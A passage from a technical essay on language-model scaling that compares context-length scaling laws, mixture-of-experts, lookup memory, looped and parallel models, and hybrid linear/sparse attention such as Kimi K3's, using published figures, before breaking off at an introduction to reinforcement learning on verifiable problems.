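Each bracketed term rises from 0 towards 1. The penalty sharply lowers the score when the input exceeds the model's context window. The longer inputs were up to 511 solved examples placed before a question, so the law describes the value of more examples, not of longer documents.

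Because the brackets are multiplied, neither resource can fully make up for a lack of the other. With the constants fitted for arithmetic problems, the compute bracket is about 0.13 for Llama 2 7B and 0.16 for Llama 2 13B, which took twice the training compute. Under this formula, the smaller model could not exceed about 13 percent, however many examples it was given.

That ceiling depends partly on the formula the researchers chose, which they fitted to versions of only two base models. On five other models, spanning about an 80-fold range of compute, most predictions were off by 7 percentage points or less, but the worst was off by 26.

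Two laws from 2026 include model size but not context length. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) has separate formulas for ordinary loss and for long-context ability, each with one term for parameters and one for training tokens. Qiao and colleagues went further by separating short-context training tokens, D_s, from long-context ones, D_l:

log(LongPPL) = A / N^α + B_s / D_s^β_s + B_l / D_l^β_l + C

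LongPPL measures perplexity only on tokens that a reference model predicts well given the full text but much worse given only nearby text, so it avoids the averaging problem described above. Qiao and colleagues fitted the law to 100 training runs with models of up to 245 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The law predicted the results of a model more than three times as large with an average error below 2 percent.

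Qiao and colleagues used 32,000-token sequences throughout, so their law cannot predict the effect of doubling the context. The fitted constant C is also negative, so the formula would eventually predict a loss below zero, which is impossible. They therefore treat it as valid only over a limited range.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes a theoretical link between context and data. It starts from the hypothesis that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power of context length, then derives how loss changes as a model learns to use longer stretches of text. If that account is right, the data term in ordinary scaling laws partly measures a model's growing ability to use context.

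### Whether context can replace parameters

A context law adds a term to the parameter law but cannot replace it. Xiong and colleagues had to fit new constants for each model size, and β was higher for larger models, which therefore gained more from each doubling of context. Their formula gives the benefit of context for a given model but does not predict how good that model will be without the added context. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026), a position paper in favor of investing in context, also treats context as a complement to pretraining. Qiu writes that the nearest counterparts to the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws are still curves for particular mechanisms.

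Context can partly replace parameters for storing individual facts. Qiu cites experiments in which a smaller model that could search a large collection of text outperformed a larger model that couldn't, at equal training compute. Search matters because keeping many facts in context takes a lot of memory. By Li's figures, a founding date requires two to five parameters, which take up at most 10 bytes. A 15-token sentence giving the same date would take up about 5 megabytes of the cache in the 70-billion-parameter example, roughly half a million times as much.

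Context is the better place for information that is new, private or needed only briefly, such as the current version of a program or a user's recent messages. Qiu expects better models to need less help selecting and summarizing such material, but they will still need access to it, because even a larger model cannot have stored a change that someone made to a file this morning.

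## Mixture-of-experts, lookup memory and looped models

In a dense model, every added parameter adds computation for every token. Mixture-of-experts and lookup memory avoid this by storing parameters that most tokens do not use. Looped and parallel models instead use the same parameters several times for each token, so a small model can do as much computation as a large one.

### One-time gains and steeper curves

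A new design can improve on an old one in two ways. Suppose that the reducible part of the loss, meaning the part above the floor, follows

reducible loss = k / C^a

where C is training compute. A design with a compute efficiency gain of 2.5 lowers k but leaves the exponent a unchanged. It improves the loss by the same percentage at every scale. A design that raises a makes the curve steeper, so its advantage grows as developers spend more.

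The table compares the two with an old design whose exponent is 0.05. It assumes the steeper design starts level with the old one.

| Rise in compute | Fall in reducible loss from a 2.5-fold gain | Fall from an exponent of 0.06 | Efficiency gain equivalent to the new exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.5% | 0% | 1 |
| 10-fold | 4.5% | 2.3% | 1.6 |
| 100-fold | 4.5% | 4.5% | 2.5 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.5% | 6.7% | 4.0 |
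| 1,000,000-fold | 4.5% | 12.9% | 15.8 |

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the exponent of 0.05 without a term for irreducible loss. With an exponent of 0.165, which is within Pearce and Song's range for reducible loss, a 2.5-fold gain would lower the reducible loss by 14 percent, but this would still be a one-time reduction.

Small experiments can easily miss a change in the scaling exponent. Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 according to the refitted law, so raising the exponent by 0.01 would change its loss by less than 0.004 over a tenfold range of compute.

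### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A standard layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and holds most of the layer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with many smaller or equal-sized ones, the experts. It handles each token as follows:

1. Attention produces a list of numbers that represents the token in its context.
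2. The router multiplies this list by a small table of parameters to get one score for each expert.
3. The software keeps the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer combines their outputs.

The next layer has its own router and experts, so a token can take a different path at each layer. A router may send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a training penalty for uneven loads. Many also include a shared expert that processes every token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that models with shared experts clearly outperform models without them.

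### Scaling laws that include sparsity

Sparsity is the share of experts that a token does not use. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, added it to the Chinchilla formula:

L(N, D, S) = E + a / N^α + b / D^β + c / (1 − S)^λ + d / ((1 − S)^δ × N^γ)

N is now the total number of parameters, and S is the sparsity. The last term lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size. The experiments covered sparsities from 0 to 98 percent and training budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 operations. At every budget, the sparser designs reached a lower loss. The best sparse model had more total parameters than the best dense one but fewer active parameters, which left enough compute to train on more tokens.

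This holds only if the total number of parameters can grow. When that number was fixed, making a model sparser helped up to a point and then hurt. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, a dense design was best for most budgets.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the same type of formula to new training runs and again found that sparser models had lower loss at all five compute budgets tested. As its title indicates, the best design for a given number of operations is not always the best on real machines. Sparser models also need more memory and more communication between chips, which Abnar and colleagues did not count.

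Researchers have disagreed about whether the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with scale. Clark and colleagues (2022) concluded that the advantage disappears above a certain model size. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes that result to the earlier study's fixed dataset. The best mixture-of-experts model for a given compute budget trains on more tokens than the best dense model, so a fixed dataset puts it at a disadvantage.

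*Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, by Ludziejewski and colleagues, allows for this by letting the exponents for parameters and data depend on the number of experts. In its fit, the compute saved by switching from a dense model to a mixture of experts grows with the training budget. At 10^22 operations, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion tokens.

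Tian and colleagues measured the advantage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute a mixture-of-experts model needs to reach the same loss. They trained more than 300 models and found that this ratio rose with sparsity and training compute. When they split the same parameters into more, smaller experts, the loss fell at first and then rose.

For a model that uses 3.1 percent of its experts, their formula gives these compute efficiency gains:

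| Training compute (operations) | Gain over a dense model |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4.6 |
| 10^22 | 7.2 |
| 10^24 | 11.5 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain from mixture-of-experts by about 1.26, which is equivalent to increasing the scaling exponent by about 10%, for example from 0.05 to 0.055. Mixture-of-experts would then be more than a one-time improvement.

To test the prediction of a sevenfold gain, Tian and colleagues trained two models on the same trillion tokens. One was dense, with 6.1 billion parameters. The other was sparse, with 17.5 billion parameters but only 0.85 billion active, so training it took about a seventh of the compute. Their final losses were within 0.01 of each other, and the sparse model had a slightly higher average benchmark score, 45.5 against 44.0.

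The sparse model did much worse on BBH, a reasoning test, scoring 35.7 against 48.0. This is one result among about 35, and the sparse model did better on some other reasoning tests. But Abnar and colleagues found a similar pattern on reading comprehension, where sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same pretraining loss. They suspect that these tasks depend on how much a model computes per token. If so, pretraining loss overstates how much sparsity helps on them, though letting the model reason at length may make up the difference.

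The evidence for a better exponent also comes from small runs. Tian and colleagues fitted their formula to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 operations. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot trained its model on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters. That training took about 10,000 times as many operations as the largest of those runs.

The fitted laws give conflicting predictions for such large runs. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, the best active size with 32 experts rises from 39 percent of the best dense size at 10^20 operations to 65 percent at 10^22. If that trend continued, the two would be equal at about 5 × 10^23 operations. In Tian and colleagues' fit, the gap widens instead. The best sparse model's computation per token falls from 65 to 56 percent of the dense model's over the same range. So at least one of these trends must fail or depend on design details.

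### Kimi K3 and its 2.5-fold gain

Kimi K3, from July 2026, shows how far one developer has taken the approach. The figures come from the *Kimi K2* paper and 华尔街见闻's reading of the K3 technical report.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Active share of parameters | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
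| Chosen share of experts | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |

Moonshot describes K3 as sparser than K2, and K3 does use a smaller share of its experts for each token, but it uses a slightly larger share of its total parameters. Most of its growth came from making the whole model larger.

Developers spread the experts over many chips, so doubling the number of chosen experts would normally double the data the chips exchange. K3 avoids this by compressing each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the chosen experts. Eight copies of 7,168 numbers and sixteen copies of 3,584 both total 57,344, so the traffic per layer stays the same. Total traffic still rises because K3 has more layers.

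Moonshot's Kimi website puts K3's overall scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times K2's. *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*, a DeepLearning.AI article, explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. The figure combines at least four changes:

- a cheaper form of attention
- "Attention Residuals", which let each layer choose which earlier layers to draw on instead of adding them all equally
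- the new arrangement of experts
- better training methods and data

Moonshot does not say how much each contributed, so the figure does not measure how much mixture-of-experts adds. Better data alone could account for much of the gain, since Patel and Han found that data had contributed more than training recipes in small models. Outsiders cannot recalculate the gain because Moonshot has not disclosed the number of training tokens, the chips or the hours of computing. They also cannot tell from one ratio whether the gain is constant or grows with compute.

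K3's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 is plausible. Patel and Han's combined factor of 44 over six years is equivalent to a factor of about 1.9 a year, and K3 came out a year after K2. But efficiency is only part of K3's improvement. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, the larger active parameter count would have raised training compute 3.3-fold, more than the gain in efficiency.

### Lookup memory

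Language models use some of their layers to work out what familiar phrases refer to. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, give an example from earlier research. As a model read "Diana, Princess of Wales", its first layers represented the last word as a country. The fourth and fifth represented a royal title, and only the sixth represented Diana herself. Cheng and colleagues, most of whom work at DeepSeek, built a module called Engram that looks up such phrases in a table:

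1. It treats variants of a token as the same, such as "Apple" with and without a capital letter.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, and applies fixed formulas called hash functions that turn each short sequence into row numbers in several tables.
3. It reads those rows, whose contents the model learned in training.
4. A gate compares what it found with the model's current representation of the token. It then multiplies the retrieved numbers by a value between 0 and 1, and the model adds the result to its own representation.

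There are almost 10^15 possible three-token sequences, far too many for each to have its own row, so unrelated phrases sometimes share one. Using several tables with different formulas makes it unlikely that two phrases share a row in every table, and the gate can suppress an entry that doesn't fit.

Engram reads the same number of rows for each token however large its tables are, so developers can add parameters to the tables without adding computation, just as they can by adding experts. Cheng and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed number of inactive parameters between tables and experts. They tested models with 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion total parameters, a tenth of which were active.

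The best split gave 75 to 80 percent to experts and the rest to memory. In the larger model, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109. Giving only about 40 percent to experts was roughly as good as giving them everything, but reducing their share further made the model worse, because a lookup table can't do computation that depends on context.

They then trained four larger models on 262 billion tokens, each with 3.8 billion active parameters:

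| | Dense | Experts only | Experts and memory | Experts and larger memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Memory parameters | none | none | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| Loss | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| MMLU | 48.6% | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 42.8% | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| PopQA (facts) | 15.1% | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |

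Moving some parameters from experts to memory lowered the loss by 0.012, about a tenth as much as moving from a dense model to experts had. Reasoning improved more than recall of facts. According to Cheng and colleagues, this is because early layers can look phrases up in the table instead of reconstructing them, which leaves more layers for harder work. The representations in the fifth layer of the model with memory most resembled those in about the twelfth layer of the model without it. PopQA scores hardly changed until total parameters grew, which fits earlier evidence that factual recall improves with total parameters.

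In a separate test, they attached tables of increasing size, up to about 13 billion parameters, to a fixed 3-billion-parameter model. Loss fell along a power law as the tables grew, with no sign of levelling off.

Engram also needs less of the fast memory that limits the size of models in use. A router cannot choose its experts until the earlier layers have finished, so the experts have to be kept in fast memory. Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so the software can fetch the rows from a server's ordinary memory while earlier layers are running. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way caused a slowdown of under 3 percent. But the best split may be different in frontier models. The largest model Cheng and colleagues trained was about a seventieth the size of Kimi K3, and they measured the split at only one level of sparsity.

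### Running the same layers several times

A looped model passes each token through the same layers repeatedly. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two such models, called Ouro, with 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. They run their layers up to four times, and a learned gate can end the loop earlier for easy tokens.

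On most benchmarks, the two models matched standard ones with two to three times as many parameters (4 billion and 8 billion). They did not reduce computation. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as many operations as one pass through 10.4 billion, which is more than the 8-billion-parameter model uses.

Zhu and colleagues found that looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but looped models were much better at combining facts. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) also found that looping is particularly useful for reasoning. On a set of simple reasoning tasks, looping a four-layer model raised accuracy 1.19 times as fast as adding new layers did.

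Ouro's competitors came from other developers with different data, so part of the saving may have nothing to do with looping. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, ran a controlled comparison. They trained 116 models on the same data, with a shared block of layers that ran one, two, four or eight times. As the number of loops rose, they made the block shorter, so every token still passed through 20 layers. They then replaced N in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of parameters:

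effective parameters = parameters used once + r^φ × looped parameters

where r is the number of loops. If φ were 1, looping a block would be as good as adding new layers. If φ were 0, it would be useless. They measured 0.46, so four loops make a block worth about 1.9 times its own parameters, and eight loops make it worth 2.6 times.

A 410-million-parameter model with four loops performed like an ordinary 580-million-parameter model but took as much compute to train as a 1-billion-parameter one. If φ were the same for Ouro, which loops all its layers, four passes would make its 2.6-billion-parameter model equivalent to one with about 4.9 billion parameters rather than 8 billion. The difference may come from Ouro's training data or from benchmarks that depend more on reasoning than loss does.

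At equal compute, the models with four loops had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than ordinary models. The gap was still 0.061 in a run with about 20 times the compute of the largest in the main experiment, so the looped models did not catch up over that range. But better designs can narrow the gap. Adding several parallel channels that carry information between loops raised φ to 0.65.

### Running one model in parallel

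In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models*, Chen, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea called ParScale. The model processes several copies of the same text in parallel, each with a different learned prefix. A small network computes a weight for each copy's prediction, and the model outputs the weighted average. Each copy, or stream, adds only about 0.2 percent to the parameter count.

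They trained models with up to 4.4 billion parameters and eight streams, all on 42 billion tokens, and fitted the formula

effective parameters = N × (1 + k ln P)

where P is the number of streams. The constant k was 0.39 for program code and 0.33 for general text. Eight streams are therefore worth about 1.8 times the parameters on code and 1.7 times on text, for roughly eight times the computation.

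Extra streams replaced more parameters on coding benchmarks than on general ones. A 1.6-billion-parameter model with eight streams averaged 39.1 percent on coding tests, nearly matching the 39.2 percent of a 4.4-billion-parameter model with one stream. On general tests, the smaller model scored 55.7 percent, slightly ahead of an ordinary 2.8-billion-parameter model at 55.2 percent. Chen and colleagues conjecture that parameters mainly help a model memorize, and computation mainly helps it reason.

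The method is most useful on a phone or another device with little memory and one user. For the 1.6-billion-parameter model, using eight streams added 22 times less memory and 6 times less delay than enlarging the model enough to get the same improvement. The delay is small because one reading of the parameters can serve all eight streams. A data center already shares each reading among many users, so it has less idle computing power for extra streams.

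### Whether these designs replace larger models

Looping and parallel streams could replace only modest increases in size. If the fitted formulas held far beyond eight loops or streams, matching a model with ten times the parameters would take about 150 loops of the whole model or, on code, about 10 billion parallel streams. Both methods get more reasoning out of a model whose size is limited by memory, but neither gives it more room for facts.

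Mixture-of-experts and lookup memory lower the cost of size, but they do not remove the need for it. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* shows what happens when the memory available to a model stays fixed. On a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes, the best number of experts falls as training compute grows:

| Training compute (operations) | Best number of experts |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 32 or more |
| 10^22 | 16 |
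| 10^23 | 8 |
| 10^24 | 1 (a dense model) |

If a model can't store more parameters but has enough compute, it does better by using all of its parameters for every token. The compute savings from mixture-of-experts therefore depend on continued growth in total parameters. Total parameters have grown since GPT-3 but active parameters have not, which is consistent with this. Mixture-of-experts has continued parameter scaling with less compute per token, and lookup memory could extend it further by moving some parameters to cheaper memory.

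## Linear, sparse and hybrid attention

Looping and mixture-of-experts change how a model uses its parameters but leave the computing resources needed for long inputs largely unchanged. Reducing those resources requires changing attention, and designers have three main options. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory. Sparse attention keeps the whole text but uses only part of it for each token. Hybrids use a more efficient form of attention in most layers and ordinary (full) attention in the rest. Hybrids have reached the size of the largest open models, and their measured benefit is mostly lower resource use.

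### Linear attention

Ordinary attention passes each match between a query and a key through an exponential function before averaging the values. Linear attention leaves that function out. The output for a query q after n tokens is then

(q · k₁) v₁ + (q · k₂) v₂ + … + (q · kₙ) vₙ

where k and v are the keys and values. Every term contains q, so the model can add up the products of keys and values as it reads and apply the query to the total. That total is a table of numbers called the state. For each token, the model takes three steps:

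1. It multiplies the token's key by its value, which gives a table the same size as the state.
2. It adds this table to the state.
3. It multiplies the state by the token's query to get the output.

The millionth token therefore takes no more computation or memory to process than the tenth. State-space models such as Mamba come from a different branch of mathematics, but Mamba 2 follows nearly the same rule, except that it multiplies the state by a number between 0 and 1 before each addition, so older content fades.

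### Why a fixed state must forget

Suppose each key is a pair of numbers and each value is a single number, so the state is also a pair of numbers. In the text, Anna is in room 5 and Ben is in room 3. If Anna's key is (1, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1), the state becomes (5, 3), and a query for either person returns the right room.

In the next part of the text, Carla is in room 9. No third pair of numbers is unrelated to both existing keys, so suppose hers is (0.6, 0.8). The state already returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4 for that key. A model that just added Carla's entry would return 5.4 + 9 = 14.4. A better method, the delta rule, adds only the missing 3.6, multiplied by her key. The state becomes (7.16, 5.88), which returns exactly 9 for Carla but now returns 7.16 instead of 5 for Anna and 5.88 instead of 3 for Ben. Ordinary attention would have kept three separate entries in its cache.

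A larger state only delays the problem. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head in Kimi K3's linear layers has a state of 128 by 128 numbers. At most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can be completely unrelated to one another, so the model loses some details of a long text.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced the rule that K3 uses, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). It combines fading with the delta rule:

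faded state = α × old state

new state = faded state + β × key × (value − value that the faded state returns for this key)

Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the correction to apply. In the example above, β was 1 and nothing faded. α is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each dimension of the key, so the model can keep some kinds of information while others fade. KDA's predecessor, Gated DeltaNet, fades the whole state at one rate (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026).

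Fading compounds with each token, so if α is 0.9, only about half a percent of an entry remains after 50 tokens. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) points out that KDA's values of α start small, so early in training the state holds mostly recent tokens. The model has to learn to retain information for longer.

The choice of rule strongly affects accuracy. Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained two-layer models to reverse random strings, recall the values paired with several keys, and track 64 stacks, which are lists that return the newest item first. As sequences grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, KDA remained the most accurate on all three tasks. Mamba 2, which fades its state but does not correct it, failed all three.

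### Sparse attention

The simplest sparse design is a sliding window, in which each token attends only to the last few thousand tokens. The model can delete older cache entries, but then it has no direct access to earlier text.

Other designs learn which tokens to read. DeepSeek introduced attention of this kind in 2025. In general, it works as follows:

1. A small, cheap scoring step compares the current token with earlier tokens, or with summaries of blocks of them.
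2. The model selects the tokens or blocks with the highest scores.
3. It applies ordinary attention to that selection and ignores the rest.

If the model selects 2,000 tokens out of a million, the main attention step takes one five-hundredth of the computation. The scoring step still has to cover the whole text, and the cache does not shrink, because the model may need the skipped entries for later tokens. Since the cache keeps every entry, a bad selection does no permanent damage, whereas a linear-attention model cannot recover a fact it has overwritten.

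*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) compares the recall of several designs, using models with 3 billion parameters that were trained and then extended to a context of 128,000 tokens. Each model had to find a pass-key hidden in unrelated text. The table shows how often each one found it.

| Design | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
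|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Sliding window of 8,000 tokens | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Mamba 2 and sliding window | 99% | 49% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Gated DeltaNet and sliding window | 100% | 50% | 26% | 13% | 7% |
| Five sliding-window layers for each full one | 100% | 93% | 88% | 69% | 21% |

An 8,000-token window covers 50, 25, 12.5 and about 6 percent of the four longer inputs. The sliding-window model's scores match these percentages almost exactly, so it evidently retrieved the pass-key only when the window contained it. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet had the same scores, which means their fixed states added almost nothing to recall.

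Pass-key retrieval is a hard test of a compressed memory because the pass-key is unrelated to the surrounding text, and training a model to predict ordinary text does little to teach it to store such details. But users often need this kind of recall, for instance to find an account number in a long file.

### How much full attention a hybrid needs

Zhang, Lin and colleagues kept some full attention in Kimi Linear because retrieval from long texts remains the main weakness of purely linear models. To find out how much was needed, they trained small models with different mixes for the same amount of compute:

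| KDA layers for each full-attention layer | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The model did best with three KDA layers for each full-attention layer, but its loss was only 0.002 lower than with a one-to-one mix. The main advantage of three-to-one over one-to-one is that it needs half as many full-attention layers. With 15 KDA layers for each full-attention layer, the model did worse than with full attention alone.

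They then trained a hybrid with 48 billion total parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and compared it with a full-attention model of the same size trained on the same data. The hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro against 47.2, so it was no worse on short inputs. At 128,000 tokens the results were more mixed:

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with RoPE | Hybrid without RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
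| RULER | 81.3 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| MRCR | 22.6 | 22.0 | 29.6 |
| RepoQA (finding code) | 63.0 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| Frames (combining facts from documents) | 60.5 | 59.9 | 58.8 |
| LongBench v2 | 36.1 | 35.4 | 35.0 |
| Average of all eight tests | 52.2 | 51.8 | 54.5 |

Full attention did better than the hybrid on three of these eight tasks, although the paper's abstract says the hybrid won on every task. The hybrid's advantage also depended on how it encodes position. The version that kept RoPE, the rotation method that works poorly at unfamiliar distances, had a slightly lower average than full attention. The winning version uses no position encoding in its full-attention layers and relies on the KDA layers, which process tokens in order, to track position. Part of the gain in long-context performance may therefore come from avoiding RoPE's weaknesses rather than from a better memory.

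The savings in time and memory are clearer. The hybrid's cache is up to 75 percent smaller because only a quarter of its layers need one. It processed inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as the full-attention model. It was clearly faster from 128,000 tokens, and 2.9 times as fast at 1 million. At that length, it generated text 2.2 times as fast for a single user, and about six times as fast when the smaller cache allowed the chips to serve more users at once.

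### Do cheaper designs scale as well?

A design that does well in small models may fall behind in large ones, so researchers compare scaling laws. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) cite two 2024 studies as the closest to theirs. One found that linear designs scaled about as well as attention-based Transformers, and the other found that hybrids could do better. Their own study is much larger, with 672 training runs, and compares Transformers with xLSTM, a design with a fixed-size state and no attention. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran a smaller comparison for Kimi Linear.

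| | xLSTM study | Kimi Linear study |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper design | fixed state only | three KDA layers for each full one |
| Model size | 80 million to 7 billion | 653 million to 1.7 billion active |
| Training tokens | 2 billion to 2 trillion | 39 billion to 128 billion |
| Context length | 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 | 4,096 |
| Exponent with full attention | 0.050 | 0.0536 |
| Exponent of the cheaper design | 0.047 | 0.0527 |

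The exponents describe how fast total loss falls as training compute grows, and those from the xLSTM study are for models trained on 22 tokens per parameter. At equal compute, xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer across almost five orders of magnitude of compute. Its loss was also lower at all three context lengths, and its advantage grew with length.

Beck and colleagues attribute the result to xLSTM's lower use of compute. When they trained each design with the best split between model size and data, models of the same size had about the same loss. But xLSTM uses less compute to relate tokens to one another, so the same amount of compute can train a larger model. This also makes xLSTM faster to run. With 16,000 tokens of input, it produced its first token in 30 to 50 percent less time than a Transformer of the same size. The study measured loss and speed but not recall, so it does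 not conflict with the pass-key results.

In both studies, full attention has a slightly better scaling exponent than the more efficient design, so the efficient design's advantage shrinks as compute grows. Zhang, Lin and colleagues report that full attention needs about 1.16 times as much compute as Kimi Linear to reach the same loss. According to their fitted curves, this factor falls from about 1.18 at the scale of their smallest run to 1.14 at that of their largest.

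If those curves continued well beyond the measured runs, they would cross at about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, close to the training compute of Kimi K2, and full attention would be better beyond that point. This is too uncertain to use as a forecast, because the crossing is at about 2,000 times the compute of the largest run, each curve is based on five models, and rounding in the published exponents alone could move it to anywhere between 0.9 and 9 × 10^24. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrid, which probably made the hybrid's results worse. Still, the evidence suggests that the hybrid gives a modest one-time saving in training, with no sign that its curve is steeper.

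### Models that train on what they read

Instead of storing a text in a table, a model can store it in its own parameters. Tandon and colleagues built such a model from a Transformer with an 8,000-token sliding window. It reads a long input as follows:

1. It predicts each token in a batch of about 1,000.
2. It calculates the loss on that batch, as in pretraining.
3. It uses backpropagation to adjust feed-forward blocks in the last quarter of its layers.
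4. It reads the next batch with the adjusted parameters.

Each of the adjusted layers also has a second feed-forward block that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

Ordinary pretraining optimizes parameters to predict well without further updates, but those parameters may not improve fastest when updated a few times. Tandon and colleagues therefore had the model update itself during training too. An outer training loop adjusted the starting parameters to lower the model's loss during these updates.

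The self-updating model, with 3 billion parameters and 164 billion training tokens, had a lower loss than full attention at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, by about the same margin throughout. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet performed worse relative to full attention as inputs grew longer. The self-updating model also processed a 128,000-token input 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

Most of the model's lead over full attention came from tokens near the start of the input, and some of it appeared before the model had made any updates. Tandon and colleagues suggest that full attention needs parameters that suit every position, while their model's starting parameters only have to suit the first batch. Near the end of a long input, the two models had almost the same loss. Their model therefore used distant text for prediction about as well as full attention, but not clearly better.

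The method needed a large store to keep up with full attention as inputs grew. In a 24-layer model, updating six or twelve layers was enough, but updating one or three was not. This fits the L²M argument that longer texts require a larger state, and suggests that six layers might be too few for inputs far longer than 128,000 tokens.

The model was as poor at exact recall as the other fixed-size memories. At 128,000 tokens, it found the pass-key 6 percent of the time, about as often as the sliding window alone. When the hidden text was a long random identifier, it succeeded 3 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for full attention. Average loss barely reflects such failures because few tokens depend on an exact string from much earlier in the text.

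Training is also slow, because the outer loop has to calculate how changes to the starting parameters affect later updates. At 8,000 tokens, the length Tandon and colleagues used for pretraining, training took 3.4 times as long as with full attention. At 128,000 tokens it was 1.2 times as fast, but developers do most of their training on short sequences.

Titans, a related design, updates a small network inside a layer so that it returns each token's value when given its key. KDA's correction step has the same goal but uses a table instead of a network. Tandon and colleagues tested a close relative of Titans, TTT-KVB, but not Titans itself. TTT-KVB found the pass-key in only 1 percent of inputs of 128,000 tokens.

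### Which designs have reached frontier scale

Kimi K3 is the clearest example of hybrid attention. Kimi describes it as built on Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of linear attention, with a context window of 1 million tokens. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers in K3's published configuration. It finds that the most common share of full-attention layers among the 2026 models it surveyed was about one in four. DeepSeek has used learned sparse attention in large open models. The leading closed laboratories generally do not disclose their designs, so outsiders cannot tell how common these methods are in frontier models.

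K3's cache for a million tokens is about 25 gigabytes, compared with 330 gigabytes for Llama 2 70B. A GB300 rack could hold the caches of about 400 inputs of that length instead of 30. The hybrid design makes the cache about four times smaller, because only 24 of the 93 layers need a cache that grows with the input. Most of the remaining reduction comes from compression, since K3's full-attention layers store just 512 numbers for each token.

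Moonshot has not compared K3 with a full-attention model of the same size, so we don't know whether K3 also uses its context better. The best evidence for better use of context is still the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear, which won five of eight tests at 128,000 tokens. MiniMax-Text-01, an earlier hybrid, scored poorly on LongBench Pro, which is a reason for caution, though its training may have contributed as much as its attention.

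The full-attention layers in hybrids also still need more computation and memory as inputs get longer. K3 would need about as much cache for 4 million tokens as it would for 1 million if all its layers used full attention.

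## Reinforcement learning and inference compute as scaling axes

Developers can also improve a model without adding parameters or changing its design, by training it further with reinforcement learning or letting it write more tokens before it answers. Both methods have raised scores a great deal since 2024, but the gains shrink as compute grows. How much a model gains from reinforcement learning also depends on how good it was after pretraining.

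### How a model of fixed size improves

Reinforcement learning for reasoning uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or programming tasks with tests. A common version works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at one problem, for example 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average from each reward. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
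4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.

If all 16 attempts fail, every number in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The base model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before this kind of training can teach it to solve that problem reliably.

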